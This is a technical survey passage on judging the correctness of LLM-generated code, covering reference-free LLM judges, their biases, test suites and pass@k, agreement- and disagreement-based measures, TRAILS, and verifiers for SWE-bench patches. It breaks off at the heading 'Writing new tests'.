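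Judges that need no reference suit reverse engineering, because an analyst of malware usually has only the compiled program. A decompiler converts it into something like source code, but with placeholder names such as `sub_401B20` and few clues to its purpose. Models can then suggest a better name, summarize the code or make it more readable. In *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated 1,233 such outputs from 1 to 5. Judges that saw no reference correlated with the experts at 63% on average, compared with 35% for traditional metrics, which did use references. No single model and prompt was best for every task, so the researchers trained a small program to choose the judge for each sample. This improved the correlation by 4.5% to 24.7% and cost 6% to 84% as much as always using the best fixed setup.

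### Reasoning models as judges

Judges have become more accurate as models have improved. In *CODE-DITING*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a range of judges, without reference answers, on nearly 3,000 Python programs written by four small code models. They ran tests to label each program as correct or incorrect. HumanEval-Judge uses an enlarged version of HumanEval with an average of 764 tests per task, MBPP-Judge uses short tasks with a similarly enlarged set of tests, and BigCodeBench-Judge uses tasks with about six tests each. Three of the researchers checked the programs that passed the original tests but failed the enlarged sets, in case a new test was wrong.

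The table gives accuracy in percent, using the best of four prompts for each general model. The first row is the accuracy of a judge that always gives the more common verdict.

| Judge | HumanEval-Judge | MBPP-Judge | BigCodeBench-Judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for every program | 75.0 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 80.7 | 70.6 | 79.5 |
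| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.4 | 78.3 | 67.5 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| CODE-DITING, 7 billion parameters | 88.3 | 80.6 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| CODE-DITING, 1.5 billion parameters | 84.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 76.7 |

GPT-3.5, which ICE-Score and CodeJudge relied on, does barely better than always giving the same verdict. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, is the best judge on all three sets, and it works best with the plainest prompt. The CodeJudge prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's average from 83.4% to 80.6%, probably because a reasoning model already analyses the program before it answers.

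DeepSeek-R1's published accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation on HumanEval-Judge fit only one split of its 48 errors, with about 13 of the 160 wrong programs accepted and about 35 of the 480 correct ones rejected. On BigCodeBench-Judge, it accepted roughly a fifth of the wrong programs and rejected a third of the correct ones. About 30% of the programs it accepted there were wrong. That might be good enough for deciding which programs a developer should look at first, but not for releasing code unchecked.

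DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so today's best models probably do better on the same programs. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), a wider comparison, also found an advantage for reasoning models. It tested 26 judges on generated programs, repaired programs and generated tests, and showed that reasoning models as small as Qwen3-8B can beat non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters.

CODE-DITING transfers some of this ability to models that run on a single graphics card. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning and a verdict for each program in a large set with known test results. Yang and colleagues kept only the cases where the verdict matched the tests, had DeepSeek-V3 remove faulty reasoning, and balanced correct and incorrect programs. They used these 17,000 examples to train two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which had averaged 73.7% and 65.2% accuracy before this training.

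The finished judge runs seven times on each program and takes the majority verdict. If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(7, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 4 to 7.

If each run is correct with probability p = 0.7, a majority vote of seven independent runs is correct with probability 0.87. The real gain is smaller because the runs are not independent. If the model tends to misread a certain loop, most of the seven runs will misread it. The general models in the table ran only once per program, so CODE-DITING's lead over GPT-4o comes partly from voting. *SE-Jury* (2025) combines judges that follow different strategies, which should be less likely to repeat one another's mistakes than seven runs of the same prompt.

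### Explaining the code before judging it

A judge can misread a program because it is already looking for faults. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a program that computes the sum and product of a list. The program starts the product at 1, so an empty list correctly gives a product of 1, but CodeJudge rejected the program for lacking a separate check for empty lists.

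CoCoA uses two model calls. In the first, a model explains in plain language what the program does. In the second, a model compares the explanation with the task, without seeing the program. The instructions for the explanation come in five levels of detail, from a general overview to an account that includes unhandled edge cases.

The test sets contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs. In most sets, GPT-4o-mini made the incorrect programs by introducing subtle errors into reference solutions. The table compares CoCoA with a judge that explains and decides in a single call. Both use GPT-4o-mini, and F1 measures how well they identify correct programs. CoCoA's figures are for the level of detail that gave the best F1 on each set.

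| Judge | HumanEval (Python), F1 | Accuracy | BigCodeBench, F1 | Accuracy | APPS, F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 40.3 | 60.8 | 33.3 | 54.4 | 12.6 | 50.5 |
| CoCoA | 72.6 | 71.5 | 69.6 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 51.2 |
| "Correct" for every program | 66.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The last row, which follows from the balance of the test sets, is needed to interpret the F1 scores. On the competition problems, CoCoA's F1 is no better than accepting everything, though it is more than five times that of the single call, and its accuracy is near chance. On HumanEval and BigCodeBench, accuracy also rises, so the improvement is real, but it is smaller than it looks in the table because the researchers picked the level of detail after seeing the results. With the worst level, CoCoA got an F1 of 43.5 and an accuracy of 61.0 on HumanEval, about the same as the single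 call.

An explanation also hides small mistakes. "The function sorts the list and returns the middle element" is a fair description of the faulty median function, but it also describes a correct one. Patel and colleagues found that most wrong programs that CoCoA accepted had slips like `<=` in place of `<`. With more detailed explanations, the judge caught more of these slips but went back to rejecting correct programs.

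### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" can't rank ten candidates for the same task, because many will tie. *In-Context Learning as an Effective Estimator of Functional Correctness of LLM-Generated Code* (Das, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead. The prompt ends with "Functionally Correct:", and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, the score is 0.75.

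The prompt also contains solved examples. The researchers had Codestral, a model with 22 billion parameters, write ten programs for each of 877 short Python tasks, and labelled them by running tests. For each new program, they retrieve the four most similar correct examples and the four most similar incorrect ones, where similarity combines the task descriptions and the programs:

similarity = α · (similarity of the tasks) + (1 − α) · (similarity of the programs), with α = 0.5.

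The judge is the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. The measure, nDCG, is higher when correct programs rank nearer the top. A correct program at position r adds 1 / log₂(r + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the total for the best possible ranking. If only one program out of ten is correct and it ranks third, nDCG is 0.5.

| Programs to rank | Same task, no examples | With examples | All tasks together, no examples | With examples |
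|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral, Python | 0.635 | 0.658 | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| Codestral, Java | 0.570 | 0.549 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| CodeLlama, Python | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.797 | 0.880 |
| CodeLlama, Java | 0.269 | 0.271 | 0.880 | 0.873 |

The examples helped most when programs for all tasks were ranked together, where a judge can do well by recognising which tasks are easy. For choosing among programs for the same task, which is what a developer needs, they made almost no difference in two cases, helped slightly in one and hurt in one. The table therefore only partly supports Das and colleagues' conclusion that examples improve both kinds of ranking.

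Another approach scores a program by its probability given the task, without asking the model a question, just as a translation can be scored by its likelihood. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with judges that assign a quality score, using HumanEval tasks in several languages. Judges, especially larger ones, did well on model-generated programs but failed to tell correct solutions from minimally changed copies. Log-probability was weaker on generated programs but consistently scored the correct solution above its altered copy.

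The median function suggests why. Suppose a model gives each of the reference's 40 tokens a probability of 0.9, except the minus sign, which gets 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.11. If the plus sign that replaces it in the altered copy gets 0.1 and nothing else changes, the copy averages −0.16, so the correct version scores higher. But a correct solution in an unusual style, with a probability of 0.8 for every token, averages −0.22, which is lower than the altered copy's score. Log-probability measures how expected the text is, so it identifies the error only when everything else is equal.

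Memorisation could explain part of its success with altered copies. HumanEval's Python solutions have been public since 2021, and a model that saw them in training would give any change a low probability. A fair test would need correct solutions that no model has seen. It would also need small errors, because many generated programs fail in obvious ways, and a judge that misses small errors will look better on them. *AXIOM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark for code judges by changing programs according to fixed rules.

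### Comments, names and order

A program's comments and variable names don't change its results, but they do affect judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2026) defines six types of this bias and illustrates one with a program that should count the primes up to 300. The program checks each number for divisors starting at 1, which divides every number, so it never finds a prime and prints 0. A judge correctly rejected the program, but accepted it after the researchers added the comment "This code is generated by code expert".

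A misleading comment can do more damage than praise because it describes what the program does. If the faulty median function had the comment "average the two middle elements when the length is even", a judge might believe it and overlook the missing code. Removing comments before judging, as Yang and colleagues did, eliminates this risk with little downside.

CoCoA is partly protected against misleading comments because its final judge reads only the explanation. When Patel and colleagues added comments that misdescribed parts of the program, CoCoA's F1 changed less than that of other methods. But the model that writes the explanation still reads the comments, so it can repeat their errors.

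To stop names from biasing a judge, a developer can replace them all with neutral ones, but good names also help the judge understand a long program. *CodeJudgeBench* found that all 26 of its judges were unstable, and that changing variable names, adding misleading comments or swapping the order of two candidates could change the result. Judging both orders and discarding verdicts that disagree would deal with the order effect, but would take twice as many judgements.

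Moon and colleagues also had judges write test cases before scoring, but the biases persisted. A test case helps only if the judge correctly predicts what the program will return, and a judge misled by a false comment can predict the wrong result for its own test.

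## Judging code by running it

A model that reads a program can overlook a wrong sign or be misled by a false comment. Running the program avoids both problems, because its results don't depend on how the code looks. A test suite checks whether the results are right for the inputs it includes. Where no suite exists, researchers compare the results of several programs for the same task, or have a model check individual results against the task description.

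### Test suites as references

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval tasks, argues for judging code by tests rather than by similarity to a reference solution, partly because human developers already judge code this way. It counts a program as correct only if it passes every test for its task.

The paper's measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them are correct, the estimate is

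pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The model's score is the average over all tasks. For a task that the model solves in 3 of 10 attempts, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 0.92. Avagian (2026), in *Correctness evaluation of LLM-generated code*, objects to values of k above 1 because they reward a model for varied output even if most of its programs are wrong.

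A test suite can only catch bugs that its inputs trigger. If a bug affects a share δ of all inputs, m random tests miss it with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. The faulty median function fails on lists of even length, so if half of all lists have even length, three random tests miss the bug one time in eight. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, eight random tests miss it 92% of the time, but 764 miss it only 0.05% of the time.

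HumanEval originally had about eight tests per task, and MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks, had three. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) presents EvalPlus, a tool that made HumanEval's test suites about 80 times larger. A language model writes typical inputs, and a program makes random changes to them, such as altering a number or duplicating a list element, while keeping their types. Running a correct solution on the new inputs gives the expected outputs. The larger suites lowered the measured pass@1 by up to 19.3%, and the project also found and corrected wrong reference solutions.

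Researchers now routinely use the enlarged suites. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) adopted them because the originals let wrong programs pass, and reports an average of 105 tests per MBPP task. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still measures correctness by pass@1 on the enlarged HumanEval. Even with more tests, models may have seen the tasks in training, and every suite depends on somebody having written a correct solution.

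A program that fails one test in a thousand gets the same pass@1 as one that fails them all. Avagian's alternative, *Test Suite Accuracy*, sorts the tests into groups by the requirement they check and takes a weighted average of the share passed in each group. If odd and even lengths are two groups of equal weight, the faulty median function scores 0.5 instead of 0. This separates models that nearly solve a task from those that don't come close.

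### Tests written by a model

If nobody has written tests, a language model can write them, but some will have wrong expected results. *CodeT* (2022) uses agreement between generated programs and generated tests to choose a program in spite of this. The model writes many programs and many tests for a task, and every program runs on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and each group gets the score

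score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass).

CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the median task. Five are correct, three have the bug with even lengths, and two forget to sort. It also writes six tests: three correct ones with odd-length lists, two correct ones with even-length lists, and one wrong test that expects 3 as the median of [1, 2, 3, 4]. The correct programs pass five tests and score 5 × 5 = 25. The three with the even-length bug pass the odd-length tests and the wrong test, so they score 3 × 4 = 12. If the two that don't sort pass only one test, they score 2 × 1 = 2. CodeT therefore chooses a correct program despite the wrong test.

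CodeT fails if enough programs share the same bug. With six faulty programs and two correct ones, the faulty group scores 24 and the correct group scores 10, so CodeT returns a faulty program. A model that misunderstands the task is also likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding, which raises the faulty group's score further.

*BACE* (2026) reduces this risk with the few example tests that often come with a task. If a group of programs fails these examples, the method lowers its confidence in both the programs and the generated tests that agree with them. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's agreement to discard wrong tests rather than to choose programs.

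CodeT remains a common baseline, but it requires a lot of computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) generated up to 500 tests per task on the enlarged HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, it reduced the limit to 100 because generating tests for the longer problems took much more computation.

### The largest group of programs

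In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) have the model write only test inputs, because writing an input is easier than working out the right result for it. Their method runs all sampled programs on these inputs and groups the programs that return identical results. The confidence score is the share of programs in the largest group. If this score reaches a threshold τ, the method returns a program from that group. Otherwise, it gives no answer.

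This is close to minimum Bayes risk decoding in translation, except that two programs either behave alike or don't. It assumes, as *UCoder* (2025) states directly, that correct programs all give the same results while wrong ones fail in different ways.

The number of samples matters because the observed share is only an estimate. If the group's true share is C, below the threshold, the probability that it reaches the threshold among n samples is at most

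exp(−n · D), where D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C)).

With a true share of 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 and 100 samples, this probability is less than 0.03%. The bound only ensures that a group that looks large really is large, not that it is correct.

Ravuri's *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), a thesis on the same method, gives the fullest results. It tests the method on LiveCodeBench, using 50 programs sampled from each of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The table leaves out seven of the 219 tasks because they accept more than one correct answer.

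| Method | Share of tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One random program | 35.1% |
| Largest group, always answering | 50.9% |
| Largest group, threshold set for at most 2% errors | 36.8% |
| Largest group, threshold set for no errors | 15.6% |

Choosing from the largest group works clearly better than choosing at random. The headline drop in errors, from about 65% to 2%, comes mostly from declining to answer the harder tasks. Ravuri also set the thresholds on the same tasks used to measure the results, so errors would probably be more common on new tasks. Even the strictest threshold is weak evidence of perfect reliability, because it covers only 33 answers, and a method with a true error rate of 9% would get 33 right in a row about one time in twenty.

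The largest group was wrong on about half of all 219 tasks. Ravuri read the programs and sorted the failures:

- 52 were too slow for the time limit, which a comparison of results can't detect.
- 31 were misunderstandings. In 17 of these the programs used an unsuitable algorithm, and in 14 they overlooked a condition in the task.
- 22 were incomplete code or one-line slips.
- 7 came from the tasks with several right answers.

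Misunderstandings are the hardest errors to filter out, because programs that overlook the same condition often agree. One HumanEval task is to sort integers by the sum of their digits, but the description doesn't explain what to do with negative numbers. The intended rule counts the first digit of a negative number as negative, so the digits of −12 sum to 1, not 3. GPT-4o's programs mostly agreed on a wrong reading of this task and three others, and all four passed the confidence threshold with wrong answers. Adding a clarifying sentence to each task fixed all four.

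### Incoherence

Functional clustering treats agreement between programs as a sign that a program is right. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from disagreement instead, because if two programs return different results for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong.

For a given model and task, let Π be a program that the model writes, X an input drawn from some distribution of typical inputs, and f* the correct function. The *error* is the probability that a random program is wrong on a random input:

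error = P(Π(X) ≠ f*(X))

The *incoherence* is the probability that two independently sampled programs, Π₁ and Π₂, disagree on a random input:

incoherence = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

Estimating the error requires the correct function, but estimating the incoherence requires only running the programs. The central result is that, for every task and every distribution of inputs,

incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

Whenever Π₁(X) and Π₂(X) differ, they can't both equal f*(X), so at least one program is wrong on X. The probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities that each program is wrong. Both programs come from the same model, so each is wrong on X with probability equal to the error, and they disagree with probability at most twice the error.

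In the median example, suppose 30% of the sampled programs have the bug, the rest are correct, and half of all inputs have even length. A random program is wrong on a random input with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Two programs disagree if exactly one has the bug and the input has even length, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. The error is guaranteed to be at least half of this, 0.105. The table gives the results for other shares of buggy programs.

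| Programs with the bug | Error | Incoherence | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The inequality holds in every row, but incoherence rises with the error only until half of the programs have the bug, and then it falls. A model that always makes the same mistake has the same incoherence as a perfect one, so a low value can come from either a good model or a consistently wrong one.

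The same proof works for a stricter definition, in which a program counts as wrong if it fails on even one input. The strict error is then 1 minus pass@1 for the task. In the example with 30% faulty programs, the strict error is 0.3 and the strict incoherence is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Valentin and colleagues also calculate how many trials a reliable estimate needs, where each trial draws two new programs and one input. Estimating incoherence to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 trials. Checking only whether it exceeds 0.05, with the same confidence, takes 59, because one disagreement is enough to decide. Even 59 trials would need 118 programs per task, so they sampled ten programs per task and reused them on 1,000 inputs. A disagreement among the ten still proves that the model makes mistakes on the task. If the ten agree, low incoherence is not guaranteed, because the trials reuse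 programs.

### Results on 16 models

The researchers tested 16 models from 2025 and earlier on the 164 HumanEval tasks and 426 checked MBPP tasks. They generated inputs by mutating each task's existing tests, as EvalPlus does. A task counts as faulty for a model if at least one of the model's ten programs gave a different output from the reference solution on some input, and as flagged if any two of the ten programs gave different outputs from each other. On average, the method flagged 69% of the faulty tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval.

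They then ranked the models by the share of tasks without any observed error, which corresponds to pass@1, and separately by the share without any disagreement. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, so the models could be compared almost as well without reference solutions.

The averages don't show the large differences between models. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, lists them in full, and the table shows a selection.

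| Model | MBPP error | MBPP incoherence | Faulty tasks flagged | HumanEval error | HumanEval incoherence | Faulty tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 94% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.11 | 72% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 65% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.27 | 0.06 | 48% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 28% |
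| Average of 16 models | 0.30 | 0.12 | 69% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 66% |

The two Claude models made the fewest errors on HumanEval, but the method flagged less than a third of their faulty tasks. When they were wrong, their programs were usually wrong in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as accurate, yet the method flagged 75% of its faulty tasks, so high accuracy doesn't always make errors harder to flag. Still, the warning signal weakens as models become more consistent, which is a concern for newer and stronger models that the study doesn't cover.

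The MBPP error is at least 23% for every model, which seems too high for such simple tasks. This is probably because mutation produces inputs that the short task descriptions never mention, such as a negative length. On these inputs, the measure counts any behaviour that differs from the reference solution's as an error, even if it is reasonable. So for some of the unflagged "faulty" tasks, all ten programs may give the same sensible answer, but one different from the reference solution's.

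Three settings affect the result, as experiments with GPT-4o show:

- **Number of programs.** Two programs per task flagged 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, ten flagged 72%, and fifty flagged 81%. The cost of sampling rose from $1.76 to $8.81 and $43.95.
- **Temperature**, which controls how much the sampled programs vary. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the flagged share on MBPP from 54% to 81%.
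- **Number of inputs.** Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 increased it only from 68% to 74%.

Incoherence is also a risky target for optimisation, because a developer could lower it by lowering the model's temperature, without making any program better. A model that always writes the same program has an incoherence of zero.

### Where the guarantee stops

The shared mistakes in the last row of the median table are the most serious limit. Tasks without any disagreement had a lower average error than tasks overall (19% versus 30% on MBPP, and 5% versus 11% on HumanEval), but those error rates are still too high to treat a lack of disagreement as proof that the code is correct.

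Tasks with several right answers cause the opposite problem. The proof assumes a single correct result for each input, so it doesn't apply if the task is to return any shortest path or the elements of a list in any order. Suppose the median task accepted either of the two middle elements for lists of even length. A program that returns the lower one and another that returns the upper one would both be correct, but they would disagree on most even-length lists. The method would then flag a task on which the model made no mistake. Avagian's definition of reliability allows for such tasks by counting a result as right if it belongs to the set of acceptable results for its input, but a user without an oracle doesn't know that set.

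Incoherence also describes a model on a task, not a particular program. In the example with an incoherence of 0.21, 70% of the programs are correct, but a user can't tell which ones from the score. The paper's summary that the method identifies about two-thirds of incorrect programs is imprecise, because the experiments count tasks. A user deciding whether to run a particular program needs a measure that applies to that program.

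### Other measures of disagreement

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, group programs as functional clustering does, but use a tool that searches for an input on which two programs differ. If the tool finds none within ten seconds, the programs count as equivalent. The uncertainty is

H = −Σ log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of programs in group c and the sum runs over all groups. The usual definition of entropy multiplies each term by p(c). Without that factor, a tiny group adds a large amount, so H mostly reflects how many groups there are.

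On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, H had a Pearson correlation of −0.51 with the share of tests that GPT-3.5's top program passed. Weighting the programs by the model's probabilities strengthened the correlation only slightly, to −0.56. The probabilities alone had a correlation of only 0.17, and an entropy method designed for ordinary text, which doesn't compare program behaviour, had a correlation close to zero. The programs' behaviour was therefore much more informative than the probability of their text.

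Sharma and David then accepted a program only if H was below a threshold. On a set balanced between good and bad programs, this gave the right decision in 81.2% of cases with weighting and 77.8% without. The paper reports a rate of 0.01% for wrongly accepted programs, but its other figures imply a rate between 1% and 2%, so the 0.01 is probably a fraction, not a percentage.

Neither the size of a group nor H takes account of how much the groups differ. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, add this. They define the distance d between two groups as the share of test inputs on which their results differ, with special values for crashes. It counts 1 if only one program crashes, 0.8 if both crash with different errors, and 0.6 if both crash with the same error. With pᵢ as the share of programs in group i, the first measure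 is

SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of groups.

The second measure, DSDE, refers to one program, the one that the user would see first. If it belongs to group s, then

DSDE = Σ pᵢ dₛᵢ, summed over all other groups i.

The table applies the measures to three sets of ten programs for the median task, where half of the inputs again have even length. In the middle column, the three wrong programs all return the same wrong result for every list. The DSDE row assumes that the user sees a correct program first, if the set contains one.

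| Measure | 7 correct, 3 with the median bug | 7 correct, 3 wrong on every list | All 10 with the median bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest group | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| H, with natural logarithms | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Incoherence | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0 |
| SDE | 0.105 | 0.21 | 0 |
| DSDE | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |

Every measure shows full confidence in the last column, where every program is wrong. If the first program in the left column had been one of the faulty ones, DSDE would have been 0.35 instead of 0.15, and the other measures would not have changed. That makes DSDE the most useful measure for deciding whether to trust a given program.

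He et al. tested the measures on LiveCodeBench by how well they separate first programs that pass all tests from those that don't. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. HonestCoder compares the programs' text and structure without running them, and semantic entropy uses a language model to group them.

| Model that wrote the programs | pass@1 | DSDE | SDE | Incoherence | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy |
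|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.534 | 0.646 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.687 |

The new measures did best with every model, including Claude Opus 4.5. On hard contest problems, even a strong model's mistakes seem to vary enough to be detected.

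SDE's large lead over incoherence is puzzling because, as the median table shows, SDE is exactly half of incoherence if no program crashes, and halving a score doesn't change how well it separates right from wrong. He and colleagues describe the older measure as recording only whether programs differ, but Valentin and colleagues' definition already counts the share of inputs on which they do. The lead probably comes from the treatment of crashes, the choice of inputs or the way the researchers ran the older tool. Computing both measures from the same results would show which.

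The new measures are faster because they use fewer inputs. They take about 5.7 seconds per task with 10 inputs, while the older tool takes about 27 seconds with 1,000. Additional inputs brought no measurable gain, and three programs with three inputs still reached 0.783 for GPT-4o mini.

These figures depend partly on the benchmark's own tests, which supplied the starting inputs and which a real user may not have. When the researchers generated inputs from the function's interface alone, DSDE for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. It also fell to 0.668 on BigCodeBench, where many tasks have several valid outputs. There the researchers grouped programs by whether they met conditions from the task description, because grouping by identical results would have put correct programs in different groups.

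### Checking the results of a single program

All these methods need several programs for the same task, which is expensive for long programs and impossible for code that a person wrote by hand. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, present TRAILS, which tests one program and uses a language model to judge the results:

1. A model reads the task description and lists three scenarios that the program should handle. For the median task, these could be lists of odd length, lists of even length and lists with repeated values.
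2. For each scenario, the model writes inputs, and TRAILS runs the program on them. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to correct the input, up to a limit.
3. TRAILS drops inputs that run the same lines of code as others and keeps at most three per scenario.
4. For each remaining input, a model sees the task description, the input and the program's result, but not the code, and decides whether the result is correct.
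5. The program passes if the share of results judged correct reaches a threshold, which worked best overall at 0.8.

For the faulty median function, the model would be given the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and the result 3, and only has to determine that the median is 2.5. Suppose TRAILS keeps nine inputs and the model rejects the results for the three with even length. The share judged correct is then 67%, and the program fails. If the model rejected only one of the nine results, the share would be 89% and the program would pass under the same threshold. This tolerance keeps an occasional wrong verdict from failing a correct program, but it also allows a program to pass with a bug that affects only one of the inputs.

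This method differs from judges that read programs mainly in that it hides the code from the model. In one example, a program had to name the winner of a coin game in which Alice moves first. When given the code, the model followed the program's logic and accepted "Bob" as the winner for an input where Alice should win. Without the code, it worked through the rules of the game and rejected the same answer.

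The researchers tested TRAILS on LiveCodeBench programs written by a small code model and on CoCoClaNeL, a set of contest programs written by people. They compared it with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes the program's state step by step without running the code, and with directly asking a model whether the code is correct. The table gives the Matthews correlation.

| Test set | Judging model | TRAILS (threshold 0.8) | HoarePrompt | Direct question |
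|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.661 | 0.605 | 0.612 |
| LiveCodeBench | Devstral Small 24B | 0.508 | 0.357 | 0.463 |
| LiveCodeBench | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.606 | 0.355 | 0.464 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.186 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Devstral Small 24B | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.212 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

TRAILS was best in all six cases, although its results on the human programs were still poor. Tambon and Papadakis chose the threshold on the same data they used for evaluation, which slightly inflates TRAILS's results. TRAILS also used 12 to 22 times as many tokens as the direct question. A fairer comparison would repeat the direct question until it used the same number of tokens, then take the majority verdict. The models had no reasoning mode or ran with it switched off, so the gain for current reasoning models is unknown.

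TRAILS can miss bugs that cause crashes because it can't distinguish a bad program from an input that the task doesn't allow. If an input causes a crash and the model can't repair it, TRAILS discards the input. In one LiveCodeBench task, a program had to turn a number x into a number y in as few steps as possible. It worked when x was at most y but fell into endless recursion when x was larger. TRAILS identified the scenario with the larger x, but every input for it crashed and was discarded, so the program passed on the remaining inputs. Similarly, the median function crashes on an empty list. If the task required a special result for an empty list, TRAILS would discard the input that reveals the bug.

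The list of scenarios can also be incomplete. Another faulty program was supposed to count all substrings of a text but counted only those starting at its beginning. The models usually proposed scenarios about the length of the text or the size of a parameter, and few proposed one about the starting position. When an input covered this case, they generally recognised that the result was wrong.

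## Patches to software repositories

Developers spend much of their time modifying existing software, where a fix may change a few lines among hundreds of thousands. When the task is to fix a bug, the source is the bug report together with the project's code, and the output is a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove. An *agent* is a language model that can run commands and edit files. It works towards the patch in many steps, and its *trajectory* is the record of its reasoning, its commands and their results.

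SWE-bench has been the standard benchmark since 2023. It takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real bug report with the developers' fix, the *reference patch*, and their tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. Suppose a project contains the faulty median function, and a user reports that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 3. A FAIL_TO_PASS test would check that this list gives 2.5, and a PASS_TO_PASS test would check that [1, 2, 3] still gives 2. A patch resolves the task only if it passes both sets.

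An agent that fails once may succeed on another attempt, so developers often generate several patches and choose one, as they do with candidate translations. A *verifier* must choose without the hidden tests, which don't exist for a new bug. It can find a passing patch only if the candidates include one.

### Reading the agent's work

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects that are not in SWE-bench. They built their verifier in four steps:

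1. Agents attempt the tasks, and each task's tests label the trajectories as successes or failures.
2. The researchers keep 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures. Some come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the others from the team's own agent.
3. A model with 32 billion parameters receives the bug report, trajectory and patch, and learns to answer YES for a success and NO for a failure.
4. The score of a new attempt is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

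The team tested the verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. A single attempt by the team's agent solved 20.6% of them. Choosing the attempt that the verifier scored highest solved 29.8% with 8 attempts per task and 32.0% with 16. At least one of the 16 attempts was right on 42.8% of the tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

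### Writing new tests

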